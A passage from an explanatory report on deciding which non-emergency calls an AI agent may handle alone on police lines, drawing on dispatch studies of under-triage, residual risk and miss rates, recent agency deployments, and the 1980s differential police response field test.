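# Limiting which cases an AI agent may handle when a routine case can become serious

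## The problem, and how emergency call handling deals with it

Organisations have begun to let AI systems handle routine cases from start to finish, such as a question about opening hours, a refund, or a report of a stolen bicycle. Before doing so, an organisation has to decide which cases the system may take and when it must pass one to a person. This is hard because some cases that look routine are dangerous from the start, and others become dangerous partway through.

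Suppose someone calls a police non-emergency line, which American police departments run alongside 911, to report loud music next door. An AI agent answers, takes the address and begins to fill in a noise complaint. Four minutes later the caller mentions screaming. Such a call is plausible, since the San Diego County Sheriff's Office advertises its AI-answered number for noise complaints and suspicious activity, as 10News reported.

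The software on the line is an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as questioning a caller, filing a report and closing the case. The police department is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for what it does. The agent's *delegated scope* is the set of cases it may handle and the actions it may take in them without a person's approval. For example, a department could let its agent take noise complaints, record addresses and text people a link to a form, but not let it tell a caller that no officer will come.

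A *serious case* is one in which a wrong or late response could cause grave harm. The deployer defines in advance which cases qualify, because a department that decides afterwards whether screaming next door counted as serious cannot honestly count its mistakes. *Under-triage* means treating a serious case as routine, such as filing a noise complaint and ending the call while an assault goes on next door. *Over-triage* means treating a routine case as serious, such as sending two patrol cars to a karaoke party. An agent that passed every call to a dispatcher would never under-triage, but it would save dispatchers very little work, so any useful scope carries some risk of both errors.

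At minute four, two things ought to happen. One is *escalation*, which raises a case to a higher priority or to someone with more authority. The other is a *handoff*, which transfers a case, with its information and the responsibility for it, from one handler to another. They often happen together, but not always. San Diego's agent can move a caller up the queue because of what the call is about, according to Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*. This is escalation, with no handoff until a dispatcher picks up. Passing a permit question to the records office is a handoff without escalation. Information is easily lost during a handoff. CRESA, the emergency communications agency in Clark County, Washington, promises in *Meet AVA* that the information its agent has gathered will be passed along with a transferred call, so the caller doesn't have to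 start again.

### What agencies let their AI agents take

Call volumes in Arlington County, Virginia, show why diverting non-emergency calls to AI appeals to call centres. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports 24,097 calls connected with fire alarms and 19,318 about towed or repossessed vehicles in 2022, compared with 839 for cardiac arrests and 320 for structure fires. (A PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a 911 call centre.) The alarm and towing calls took up about three hours of every shift.

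Since the summer of 2025 a number of American agencies have put AI agents on their non-emergency lines. Six of them, in order of date:

- Fairfax County, Virginia, tested an agent on August 19, 2025. It took only calls that needed no police, fire or ambulance response, and Fairfax County gave as examples questions about permits and "noise complaints from last week". A planned second phase would add reports of thefts that happened days ago and minor property damage.
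- San Diego County's sheriff put a voice agent from the company Hyper on the line on March 6, 2026. It answers questions about jail records, concealed-weapon permits and office hours, and it routes other callers. Live dispatchers keep every call that needs a deputy. East County Magazine's *San Diego County Sheriff’s Department using new AI tool* (2026) lists five conditions that force a handoff: the system detects an active emergency, it cannot understand the request, the caller needs a language it does not support, something unusual or inconsistent turns up, or the request falls outside its standard procedures.
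- Colorado Springs began testing an agent from the police-technology company Axon on April 29, 2026, with staff monitoring the calls, and launched it that September, as Smith (2026), in *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, reported. The agent does the initial triage. Deputy Chief John Koch said in KOAA's *Colorado Springs police testing an AI system for answering non-emergency calls* that a disturbance, a fight or any violence sends the call to a human call taker immediately.
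- Lake County, Indiana, has an agent named AVA on non-emergency calls. By October 2026 it had handled more than 35,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.
- Boulder, Colorado, announced an Axon agent for its non-emergency line in October 2026. Human dispatchers would then have more time for urgent calls involving threats to public safety, wrote Ankeney (2026), in *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*.
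- Salt Lake County scheduled its launch for December 4, 2026. The agent answers routine questions, such as how to file a police report, and any emergency goes to a live dispatcher, the centre's director said in KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

Fairfax, San Diego, Colorado Springs and Salt Lake County all keep the agent off 911, but New Orleans was testing one on 911 calls in July 2026, according to the Shreveport Times' *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026). Keeping the agent off 911 limits which line it works on but not which cases reach it. Callers are the first to classify any case, because they choose which number to dial based on whatever they happen to know, as the caller with the noisy neighbours did in dialling the right number for loud music.

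Inside the line, the limits differ a good deal, as the loud-music call shows. Fairfax's test would probably have excluded the call from its first sentence, since music playing now, unlike last week's music, may need an officer. San Diego's agent would answer, then bring in a dispatcher once it was clear that the caller wanted a deputy. In Colorado Springs, the outcome depends largely on whether loud music counts as a "disturbance", a word that some police departments use for noise complaints. Salt Lake County's agent is meant to answer questions, so a live noise complaint seems to fall outside its scope. On paper, then, several of these agencies would have a person on the call before the screaming came up, which is a strong argument for a narrow scope. But the agencies are only stating what they intend, mostly through local news reports, and these statements don't show how often an agent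 keeps a call that it should have passed on.

### Who decides what during a call

A call centre handles a call in five steps: intake, classification, priority, response and closure. Different people may handle these steps in a large centre, while staff in a smaller one move between roles. For example, the City of Boulder's *Boulder Police and Fire Communications Center* says that all 25 of the centre's dispatchers train for 911 call taking, medical dispatching and radio dispatching.

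*Intake* is the first exchange, in which the caller describes the case and the call taker classifies it, so the first two steps overlap. The call taker decides what to ask and when to stop, usually with the help of a script. According to Lake County Emergency Communications, every call taker in the county is certified in medical, fire and police protocols. These protocols are set sequences of questions.

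The answers then determine the type of call. The written procedures of the San Diego County Sheriff's Office separate incidents that meet "in-progress criteria" from those that dispatchers enter as a "report call". An incident meets the criteria if someone needs or requests medical aid, regardless of when it happened, or if there is a better chance of catching the suspect or protecting people or property. SECOMM's *Aurelian Call Assistant* describes part of the scope of an agent in Washington state roughly as crimes "no longer in progress". A rule that lets an agent take any such crime needs similar exceptions, because a caller reporting last night's assault may still be bleeding.

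Managers largely decide the priority in advance by assigning one to each type of call, so it depends heavily on which type the call taker chooses. Once the loud-music call is entered as a noise complaint, it stays near the bottom of the queue until somebody changes the entry, whatever is happening in the house.

The radio dispatcher decides how to respond. Boulder's dispatchers can send police, firefighters, an ambulance, animal protection, code enforcement or park rangers. Many departments handle minor calls by taking a report over the telephone without sending anyone, or by visiting later, a practice known as differential police response.

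After an officer goes to the scene, they report what they found and the dispatcher closes the record. If nobody went, the call taker closes it based only on what the caller said, so a wrong classification can go uncorrected.

AI agents take over more of this sequence in some places than in others. In Volusia County, Florida, the agent does the intake and writes up the call, and a dispatcher checks that the entry makes sense before sending it on, according to ClickOrlando's *Isn't here to take your job* (2025). The Phoenix Police Department's system makes a more consequential decision. When someone reports a vehicle break-in, the AI determines whether an online report is enough, and a human operator takes the call only if an officer has to go.

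Arlington's system, an early and fairly simple one, can handle a call from start to finish. It asks for the reason for the call and compares the answer with lists of phrases that earlier callers used. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the reason (for example, "storm"), offers to text a link to the right web page, sends the link and disconnects. Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a call taker. Calls from those who do not opt out become *kept cases*, which the agent handles to the end without passing them to a person. No employee of the centre judges at any step whether a kept case is routine.

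### Three ways to misjudge a case

The screaming came up at minute four. That could have happened in at least three ways, and a safeguard that works for one may do nothing for the others.

The danger may have been there from the start without the caller mentioning it. Perhaps the screaming began before the call, but the caller thought of it as a noise complaint and answered only what the agent asked. It helps to ask every caller, however routine the complaint, whether anyone is hurt, fighting or calling for help, because listening more carefully does little when the caller hasn't mentioned the danger. The question adds a few seconds to each routine call and puzzles some callers.

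The caller may also mention a sign of danger that the agent misreads. The agent could take "They're screaming and carrying on over there" as a description of a party, and speech recognition can miss the word "screaming" altogether. San Diego's system considers a caller's entire statement rather than just listening for keywords, according to its communications coordinator in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026). That should keep it from treating "this music is killing me" as an emergency, but it could also lead the system to dismiss the screaming as party noise.

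A deployer needs a check against misreading that does not depend on the agent's own interpretation. One such check is a *hard trigger*, a fact or event that forces escalation whatever the agent's estimate of risk. For example, the word "screaming" would send the call to a dispatcher even when the agent is sure the call is about a party. Arlington's confirming question is a weaker check, which lets the caller say no if the agent has misunderstood. Volusia's dispatchers provide another when they look over the entry. Some of the safeguards that agencies describe are weaker than they seem because they still depend on the agent's interpretation. A rule that the agent must hand over the call when it detects an emergency works only if the agent has read the emergency correctly. San Diego's rule about requests the agent cannot understand has a similar gap, because an agent that has misunderstood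 a caller may not detect the misunderstanding.

The remaining possibility is that the danger arose later. There was only music at minute one, and a fight broke out next door at minute four, so the caller would truthfully have answered "no" to a question at intake. The agent therefore has to keep checking for as long as it has the case, and once more before closing it. Volusia County's sheriff told ClickOrlando about a roughly similar call. A caller reported a crash with no injuries, a passenger then mentioned chest pains, and the agent transferred the call to a 911 dispatcher. This shows that a transfer in mid-call can work, but one success that the sheriff chose to describe is little evidence of how many calls the agent missed. The passenger's chest may also have hurt from the moment of impact, in which case an earlier question might have caught it. If the fight breaks out after the caller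 has hung up, checking during the call won't find it. The caller then needs an easy way back to a person, or somebody at the centre needs to follow up.

Human call takers make all three mistakes too. Lake County's centre alone answers more than 670,000 telephone calls a year, and centres like it log what the call taker decided. Researchers can compare those decisions with what officers, ambulance crews or hospitals found, so dispatch is one of the few fields where anyone has measured how often a case that looked routine was serious.

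## Estimating how many routine-looking cases are serious

Before letting an agent take noise complaints, a police department can check how often past complaints proved serious. It can do this by comparing the call taker's classification of each one with what the officer or ambulance crew found.

An agency should sort its old cases by the type that the call taker entered first. If it uses the type on the closed record instead, noise complaints that turned out to be assaults will be counted as assaults, and noise complaints will wrongly appear safe. In *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service* (2021), Simpson and Orosco, who have both worked as police dispatchers, urge police agencies to publish both the first and the final type of every call.

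### Four counts and the rates they give

Each old case falls into one of four groups:

| | Serious when somebody checked | Routine when somebody checked |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as serious | a | b |
| Treated as routine | c | d |

Three rates come out of these counts:

- *Miss rate* = c ÷ (a + c), the share of all serious cases that call takers treated as routine.
- *Residual risk* = c ÷ (c + d), the share of cases treated as routine that were in fact serious.
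- *Over-triage rate* = b ÷ (a + b), the share of cases treated as serious that were in fact routine.

Researchers calculate over-triage, the last measure in the list, in different ways. *Calculating trauma triage precision* uses the formula in the list, while *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* divides b by b + d, which gives the share of all routine cases that set off a false alarm. The over-triage figures below use the list's formula.

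Residual risk answers the question a deployer has about scope, which is how many of the cases the agent keeps will be dangerous. The miss rate describes how well intake separates serious cases from routine ones. A simple relation connects them:

residual risk = miss rate × share of all cases that are serious ÷ share of all cases treated as routine

Where serious cases are rare, a call centre can therefore miss most of them and still report a small residual risk.

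### Abdominal pain in the Western Cape

The public ambulance service in South Africa's Western Cape province gives each emergency call a high or low priority. Call takers choose the priority from the caller's description, using policy or experience rather than a strict script. The ambulance crew later assigns the patient a colour on the South African Triage Scale. In *The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*, Binks, Wallis and Stassen (2025) matched call priority with triage colour for 242,576 responses between October 2018 and September 2019. They counted red and orange patients as high acuity, or serious, and yellow and green patients as low acuity.

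For abdominal pain, the Western Cape study gives these counts:

| | Serious on scene | Routine on scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 44 | 133 | 177 |
| Low priority | 1,275 | 11,844 | 13,119 |

The residual risk is 1,275 ÷ 13,119, or 9.7%. The miss rate is 1,275 ÷ (44 + 1,275), or 96.7%. The study reports both as under-triage, with the miss rate under the heading "modified". The over-triage rate is 133 ÷ 177, or 75.1%.

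Of all 13,296 abdominal-pain calls, 1,319 (9.9%) were serious, so the 9.7% residual risk means that a call marked as low priority was about as likely to be serious as any other. An agent that kept every abdominal-pain call without asking a question would have had a residual risk of 9.9%. The miss rate shows this failure to sort, but the residual risk can look fairly good on its own.

Other types of call in the same data go wrong in the opposite way:

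| Type of call | Low-priority calls | Serious among them | Residual risk | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 13,119 | 1,275 | 9.7% | 96.7% |
| Assault | 18,676 | 2,328 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 300 | 86 | 28.7% | 5.7% |
| Motor vehicle accident | 69 | 11 | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| All calls | 164,990 | 25,219 | 15.3% | 46.3% |

Call takers gave nearly every chest-pain call a high priority, so they missed few of the serious ones. But of the 300 chest-pain calls they gave a low priority, 86 were serious. Chest pain therefore ranks as safer than abdominal pain by the share of serious cases missed, but as less safe by the share of low-priority calls that were serious. The number of serious patients given a low priority also matters, and it was much higher for abdominal pain, at 1,275.

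The American College of Surgeons treats under-triage below 5% as acceptable for trauma patients, and the Western Cape study uses that limit because it lacks a better one. Under-triage of motor vehicle accidents is well below 5% when measured by miss rate, but three times the limit when measured by residual risk. A contract that requires "under-triage below 5%" without giving a formula is therefore ambiguous. Hospitals also calculate under-triage in different ways. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, a Swedish study, reports 47 under-triaged patients as 11.2% of one group and 28.8% of another, and guidance from the Washington State Department of Health, *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021), gives two methods on the same page.

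### What counts as serious

Figures for abdominal pain in Los Angeles are far more reassuring. In *Safety of Tiered-Dispatch for 911 Calls for Abdominal Pain*, Abramson, Sanko and colleagues (2019) reviewed 33,267 such calls to the city's fire department to find out whether it was safe to send a basic ambulance without paramedics. They found seven patients (0.021%) who needed resuscitation, defibrillation or help keeping an airway open before reaching hospital. This is about one call in 4,750, compared with one in ten in the Western Cape.

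Some of the gap arises because the Los Angeles study included only patients over 15 whom the caller described as alert and breathing normally, and left out injuries. The two populations probably differ in health as well. But the definition of "serious" also has a large effect. In the Los Angeles records, 240 of the same patients, or 0.72%, had dangerously low blood pressure. Counting them as serious makes the estimated rate of serious cases 34 times as high. The study also had no data on hospital outcomes, so a patient who had surgery that night for a burst appendix would have counted as routine.

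The researchers' narrow definition suited their question, which was who might die for lack of a paramedic while waiting for an ambulance. Every patient got an ambulance, in about seven minutes on average. An agent that keeps a case may send nobody, so its deployer has to count harm that develops over hours. For that purpose, 0.021% would be the wrong figure to use even in Los Angeles.

Estimates for injuries also depend on the definition of a serious case. *Calculating trauma triage precision* applies several definitions of major trauma to one group of nearly 1,400 patients. Depending on the definition, between 132 and 641 patients had major trauma, and the miss rate ranged from 12.9% to 28.4%. A deployer could sensibly fix two definitions before counting, a narrow one for immediate danger to life and a broader one for harm that a prompt response would have prevented. Using both would show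 whether a case type looks safe only under the narrow definition before an agent takes it.

A case type can also contain two groups with very different risks. Binks, Wallis and Stassen (2026), in *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, examined 11,012 abdominal complaints from the Western Cape records and found that 9.5% were serious. The share was 6.7% among patients who could walk and about half among those who could not. Asking callers whether the patient can walk could therefore separate a fairly low-risk group from a very high-risk one, provided that their answers are as accurate as the crews' records.

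The same paper shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. Its statistical model classified 4,942 of 5,464 test cases correctly, or 90.4%. Treating every case as routine would have been just as accurate, because 4,942 of the cases were routine. The model identified only 107 of the 522 serious cases, a miss rate of 79.5%, and 7.9% of the cases it called routine were serious. Half of the model's alarms were correct, which the paper's discussion misreports as the model identifying half of the serious cases.

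### How often medical call takers miss serious cases

Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, reviewed research on dispatch systems in several countries. They searched five databases for studies published from 2012 to May 2017, independently screened the 1,445 results, and kept 18 studies. They rated each study with GRADE, a standard scale for the quality of medical evidence. Seventeen of the 18 rated low or very low, largely because most researchers had looked back through existing records. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to average the results.

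Dispatchers missed between 7% and 34.1% of cardiac arrests, and between 13.6% and 46.7% of strokes. The two ends of the stroke range partly reflect different choices about how many false alarms to accept. The tool that missed the fewest strokes, in Salt Lake City, correctly ruled out only 26.6% of the patients who had not had a stroke, while the tool that missed the most, in Berlin, correctly ruled out 97%.

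Stroke is hard to recognise partly because callers describe something else. In the Salt Lake City study, more than one stroke patient in ten came in as a "sick person", and more than another one in ten as a fall. A deployer that planned to let an agent handle minor falls would want to know how many falls were strokes. These studies started with patients who had a hospital diagnosis of stroke and traced them back to their calls. This is a sound way to find the miss rate, since a hospital diagnosis is more reliable than a judgment made at the scene. But it does not give the residual risk, which would require following all the ordinary falls forward to see which were strokes.

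A system can raise many false alarms and still miss serious cases. Bohm and Kurland cite a Dutch system for sending helicopters to badly injured patients, which had an over-triage rate of 44% and an under-triage rate of about 20%.

Studies that follow every call forward are more useful for setting an agent's scope. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015), in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, did this in the Swiss canton of Vaud, and Bohm and Kurland included their results. Among the newer studies, Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues (2020), in *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre*, covered 148,979 assessments in Geneva. Alshehri, Pigoga and Wallis (2020), in *Dispatcher Triage Accuracy in the Western Cape Government Emergency Medical Services System*, analysed an earlier year of the South African data. All of them reported residual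 risk under the name of under-triage. Their figures also allow the miss rate to be worked out:

| Service and period | Share of cases that were serious | Miss rate | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaud, 2011 | 14% | 14% | 4.6% |
| Geneva, 2014–2019 | 21% | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| Western Cape, 2016–2017 | about 21% | 50.8% | 16.2% |
| Western Cape, 2018–2019 | 22.5% | 46.3% | 15.3% |

Geneva's dispatchers missed a slightly smaller share of serious cases than Vaud's, but their residual risk was higher because more of their cases were serious. A deployer therefore cannot use the residual risk of another service, or of its own 911 line, as its estimate. If a non-emergency line had call takers as good as Geneva's but only one serious call in 100, its residual risk would be about 0.3%. The actual risk may be higher, because people who dial the non-emergency number in a real emergency have often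 failed to see the danger themselves, and their calls may be harder than average to classify.

The Western Cape's figures for the two periods are close, which is mildly encouraging for using last year's records to predict next year's risk, but it took a very large number of records to get figures that steady.

All four rows rely on what ambulance crews recorded, and crews make mistakes. In *Assessing use of the South African triage scale*, Mould-Millman (2022) found that Western Cape crews applied the scale consistently but not very accurately, with an under-triage rate of 30%. If crews mark serious patients as routine, dispatchers who made the same mistake appear to have been right.

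The estimate also depends on when the patient's condition is measured. Where a patient had several entries, the 2025 Western Cape study used the last one, so someone who could hardly breathe when the ambulance arrived but improved with treatment could be counted as a routine case. Geneva's crews score the patient's worst condition during the visit, which is better for this purpose. However, Larribau and colleagues had to drop 34,915 responses, 19% of those otherwise eligible, because nobody had recorded a score.

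### What officers find when they arrive

Police calls are harder to grade than medical ones because officers have no equivalent of a blood-pressure reading. The cleanest and oldest evidence comes from 1977, when trained observers rode with officers from 24 American police departments for 900 shifts and wrote down what each call sounded like over the radio and what it turned out to be. Klinger (1997), in *Investigating the Scope of Measurement Error in Calls-for-Service*, reanalysed their notes on 2,853 dispatched calls.

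Of these calls, 883 involved one of eight types of crime, ranging from trespass to sexual assault. Dispatchers had sent out 165 of the 883 as non-criminal, a miss rate of 19%. They had sent out 1,948 calls as non-criminal in total, so the residual risk was 8.5% (165 of the 1,948).

Many of the missed crimes were minor, including 26 acts of vandalism and 17 trespasses. If only assaults, sexual assaults and robberies count as serious, 85 missed cases remain. The residual risk then falls to 4.4%, but the miss rate rises to 35%, because dispatchers were worse at spotting violence than crime in general. They missed 40% of the non-sexual assaults. About one in 25 calls radioed out as non-criminal was an assault.

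These figures are nearly fifty years old and come from a few thousand calls, so they are a poor guide to any department's exact rate today. Klinger also notes that an argument can turn into an assault before officers arrive, so dispatchers may have classified some of the 165 calls correctly at the time. Those calls still count for a deployer, because the caller needed help either way.

Modern police datasets are much larger. Lum, Koper and Wu, in *Can We Really Defund the Police?*, analysed millions of 911 calls from nine American agencies. It is hard to find out what happened on each call, because the only evidence is usually the code an officer entered when closing it.

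Simpson and Orosco used such codes from Chandler, Arizona, for 515,155 telephone calls between 2013 and 2019. They grouped the city's 109 call types into 30 categories and compared the dispatcher's category with the officer's. The two matched for 85% of calls. Among calls where an officer formally made contact with someone, they matched for 94%. Agreement varied a great deal:

| Dispatcher's category | Officer closed it in the same category |
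|---|---|
| Alarm | 99% |
| Theft | 87% |
| Disturbance | 85% |
| Mental health | 65% |
| Domestic disturbance | 58% |
| Assault | 51% |

The 15% of disturbance calls that changed codes includes both calls that became assaults and calls that became requests for general help, so it should not be read as a residual risk. About half of the calls entered as assaults ended up as something else, and much of that may have been over-triage. To estimate the risk, a deployer should decide which final codes are serious and count only the changes into those.

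Agreement can also be high because officers didn't check the dispatcher's code. Simpson and Orosco suspect that some officers leave it in place when they close a call. Officers also use judgement when they choose a code, such as whether a shove was an assault, and when they decide whether the incident deserves a report. Of the calls that both dispatcher and officer had labelled as drugs, only 47% had a drug crime report. Simpson and Orosco cite political pressure and the paperwork that a crime report creates as reasons to distrust the reports too.

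Call takers also differ, so a department's average for a call type may hide a few people who classify it badly. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) suggests routine debriefs where call takers, dispatchers and police discuss how they coded and handled particular calls. A department could review a few hundred noise complaints this way to learn how far to trust its codes before basing an estimate on them.

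### Baltimore's estimate of which calls could go elsewhere

*A Model to Assess the Feasibility of 911 Call Diversion Programs* is the closest thing in police research to a calculation of scope. The 2024 study asks which calls Baltimore could send to unarmed civilian teams, typically a paramedic and a social worker. It draws on about 2.5 million calls from the public between July 2014 and June 2020. For each type of call the researchers estimated the chance that it ended in a recorded "Part I" crime, a category of major offences that the FBI uses, and the chance that it needed a police officer. They then compared three rules:

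| Rule for sending a call to civilians | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Copy the call types that Albuquerque, Atlanta, Denver and Houston already divert | 22% |
| Less than a 1% chance of a Part I crime and less than a 10% chance of needing police | just over 40% |
| Less than a 1% chance of a Part I crime | 57% |

The researchers rightly call their 1% and 10% thresholds "ultimately arbitrary". A threshold that sounds strict can allow many bad outcomes when calls are common. If a city had 10,000 noise complaints a year, 99 of them could be serious crimes and the rate would still fall below the 1% threshold. In Baltimore, though, loud-noise calls rarely led to a recorded crime or needed an officer, which supports letting someone other than the police take them.

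Part I crime is a poor stand-in for a serious case, though. Larceny is on the FBI's list, and 40% of larceny calls in Baltimore ended in a Part I crime, so all three rules keep larceny with the police. But Fairfax County planned to give its agent larceny cases such as a bicycle stolen days earlier. Calls about suicide have less than a 1% chance of a Part I crime and pass the loosest rule, though few calls are more dangerous. Based on officers' own assessments, a suicide call has a 24% chance of needing police, so the middle rule excludes it. The four cities' programmes divert some such calls anyway, because a trained civilian may do better than an officer.

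The main reason not to apply the 57% to AI agents is that if an agent takes a report and ends the call, no one is at the scene to discover a mistake. A civilian team goes there, sees what is happening and can retreat and call the police. The researchers put false negatives, meaning calls wrongly marked as suitable for civilians, at 3.6% under the four cities' rule, and they assumed that the team would discover the mistake.

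Baltimore's outcomes also depend on how police responded to the calls. The researchers counted a call as not needing police if the officer recorded that the trouble had "abated" on the scene, but sometimes it had abated because a patrol car pulled up. They give the example of drug calls, only 6.6% of which led to a police report, perhaps because people leave when officers arrive. An estimate based on those records describes how noise complaints and drug calls turn out when the police go, and the cases an agent keeps may turn out worse.

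### Cases that nobody checked

Records are scarcest for the calls an agent is most likely to get. Call takers settle many calls themselves, and Simpson and Orosco point out that these often leave no formal record, so their data omit crimes that a call taker mistook for simple enquiries. The Western Cape and Geneva studies likewise cover only cases that a crew assessed.

A deployer can fill part of this gap by randomly sampling old calls that ended without a visit. Staff can listen to the recordings, phone the callers, and search for later emergency calls from the same address. Some callers won't answer, and those who came to harm may be among them, so the sample will probably slightly understate how many of the calls were serious.

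The sample also has to be large. If staff check 300 random calls and find no serious case, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, using the standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of calls checked to get an upper limit at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one call in 1,000 is serious, staff would have to check about 3,000 calls and find no serious case. Few departments will do that for every type of call. They could begin with the types an agent would handle most often, because a small error in the estimated risk there would affect the most people.

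## Choosing which cases the agent may take

Once a police department has estimated how often each type of call turns out to be serious, it can decide which types to give the agent. If noise complaints look safe enough, the department still has to decide whether the agent may take one from a caller who sounds frightened, and whether the agent may close the complaint or only record it.

### Permitted cases and forbidden cases

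A deployer can list the cases the agent may take and send everything else to a person, or list the cases the agent must not take and leave it the rest. The two lists could initially describe the same scope, but a call that nobody anticipated would go to a person under the first and to the agent under the second.

Suppose a caller says that a delivery van has been outside for two hours with its engine running, and that the driver hasn't moved. The driver may be asleep, or may have had a stroke. An agent that had to hand over only calls about disturbances, fights or violence would keep this one, perhaps as a parking complaint. An agent with a list of permitted cases would pass it to a dispatcher, unless an entry on the list was broad enough to cover it.

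A permitted list is much easier to write well than a forbidden list, because the deployer has to foresee only the cases it wants the agent to handle, rather than every kind of danger. However, a permitted list also sends many odd but harmless calls to a person. That seems acceptable on a police line, where an unnecessary transfer takes up a few minutes of a dispatcher's time and a call the agent wrongly keeps can lead to a death, but it would be harder to justify on a library's helpline.

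A permitted list protects callers only if its entries are narrow. "General enquiries" would probably include the van case. Even a narrow entry such as "loud music" needs exclusions, because some complaints about loud music are also about screaming. A short list of permitted cases, each with its own exclusions, is probably most workable.

### Limits on cases and limits on actions

Limiting the cases makes it less likely that the agent will handle a serious one. Limiting the actions reduces the harm when it does.

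Suppose the agent mistakes the screaming next door for party noise. If it may only record the complaint and add it to the dispatcher's queue, a person will still see the entry, and the mistake delays help for the victim. If the agent may tell the caller that no officer will come and then close the record, probably nobody will look at it again.

A deployer can sort actions by what would happen if the case turned out to be serious. Answering a question, taking down an address and texting a link do little harm in themselves. Closing a case, cancelling a response and lowering a priority are riskier because each removes a chance for somebody to notice that the case is serious. Reassuring a caller is also risky, since a caller who is told it is safe to go back inside may do so.

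Limiting an agent's actions is no substitute for limiting the cases it takes. An agent that only takes notes can still delay help by spending four minutes questioning someone who needs an ambulance.

### Why the type of case is too coarse

Police departments faced this problem when they tried to stop sending a patrol car to every call. In 1980 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, published a plan for testing differential police response in three cities. Lewin and Acevedo (1980), in *Differential Police Response to Calls for Service*, noted that many departments sorted calls by codes taken from state statutes or local ordinances. One code could cover situations that needed different responses. "Burglary", for instance, could mean that someone was breaking into a house during the call, or that a family had returned from holiday and discovered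 an earlier break-in.

Call takers usually collected little beyond the code. In a survey that Lewin and Acevedo cite, only 35% of departments gave their telephone operators written instructions for different kinds of call, and only 41% used a standard set of questions. This mattered less when a patrol car went to most calls, because the officer could find out the rest. When no officer goes, the call taker has to get that information during the call.

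The plan offered a starting point, a grid from an earlier study that classified incidents by kind and time of occurrence. The eight kinds separated injuries from property losses, major harm from minor, and harm already done from harm that might still happen. An incident was "in progress", "proximate" if it had happened less than an hour before the call, or "cold" if it was older. Under this scheme, a prowler outside a house is more urgent than a completed burglary, even though only the burglary has caused a loss.

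Call types also depend on who assigns them. Researchers at the Vera Institute, a criminal-justice research organisation, coded recorded 911 calls and matched the call takers' codes only half the time. If the agent's scope is defined by call type alone, which calls it gets will depend partly on who coded them. People would probably agree more often on specific facts, such as whether a theft happened over an hour ago or whether anyone is bleeding.

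### The field test in Garden Grove, Greensboro and Toledo

*Evaluation of the Differential Police Response Field Test* (McEwen, Connors and Cohen, 1986) describes a test in Garden Grove, California (about 123,000 people), Greensboro, North Carolina (156,000), and Toledo, Ohio (355,000). The aim was to send patrol cars immediately to fewer non-emergency calls without leaving callers less satisfied. The police departments planned the new system for eight months and then tested it for ten.

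The departments first tried to build their classification by listing the attributes of each type of call. This was slow and tedious, so they adapted a model from earlier research. The model combined a category of event with descriptors, such as when the event happened, whether anyone was hurt and whether officers might catch a suspect. Each city then wrote its own version.

Garden Grove's was the simplest. The call taker entered four characters:

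| Character | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| First | Kind of event | For example, 1 for a crime against a person, 2 for a disturbance, 4 for a crime against property |
| Second | Time | 1 in progress, 2 just occurred, 3 cold |
| Third | Injury | 0 none, 1 actual, probable or potential |
| Fourth | Response | 0 immediate patrol car, 1 patrol car because of an override, 2 the unit that handled calls without a visit |

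The code 1210 meant a crime against a person that had just occurred, had caused an injury, and needed a patrol car at once. A theft reported well after it happened, with no injury, and left to the telephone staff would be 4302. The dispatch software used the code to set a priority. Because the code records both the facts and the response, a supervisor can look for combinations that should not occur. For example, 4312 would mean that somebody settled a call by telephone despite an injury.

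Greensboro had 75 types of call, a five-digit descriptor and nine priorities. A call taker there could settle a call by post, by telephone or by asking the caller to come in, but only if it passed six tests:

- Nobody at the scene was injured.
- Nobody was in imminent danger of injury.
- The event was not in progress with a risk of injury or damage.
- It had not happened so recently that sending someone would help.
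- There was no significant physical evidence at the scene.
- There were no suspects or witnesses to interview.

A burglary could lead to at least three responses. If it was in progress or had happened in the past half-hour, the police sent a patrol car. If it was older but had left evidence, they sent a civilian evidence specialist. If it was older and the victim needed only a report, an officer took the report by telephone.

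Toledo let its telephone unit take misdemeanour assaults as well as petty theft, but a patrol car had to go if the suspect was still nearby, if there was physical evidence or if the caller demanded one. Toledo's descriptors also covered callers who were too excited, confused or young to explain the problem. This is useful for AI agents because it makes doubt about the caller's answers a reason to send someone. For noisy parties, an officer could telephone the household with a warning, which would have dealt with loud music but revealed little about screaming.

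The cities set different time limits for counting a crime as recent. Toledo's limit for property crimes was five minutes, while Greensboro's limit was 30 minutes, so a bicycle theft that happened 20 minutes before the call would have counted as recent in Greensboro but not in Toledo. The right limit depends on what a fast response could still achieve, and a deployer has to choose it for each type of case.

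### Choosing responses without using them

Call takers practised for about four months before any caller got a different response. They asked the new questions, classified each call and selected a response, such as a telephone report, but the departments still dispatched the call in the old way. The trial revealed only minor problems, and the departments revised some codes and procedures as a result.

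Supervisors and project staff also listened to a random sample of each call taker's recordings and checked whether the call taker had followed the procedures. The error rate in the three cities was between 5% and 13%. In Garden Grove, three-quarters of the errors came from asking too few questions or getting too little description of possible suspects. One or two call takers in each city made most of the errors. A department can retrain one or two people, but errors by an AI agent could be more widespread because the same agent may answer every call and repeat its mistake in all of them.

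A trial of this kind suits an AI agent well. The agent can listen to calls or recordings and mark the ones it would have kept, while people go on handling them. If an officer visits anyway, the department can compare the agent's choice with what the officer found. This comparison gives the residual risk for the proposed scope before any caller depends on the agent.

### The comparison and its results

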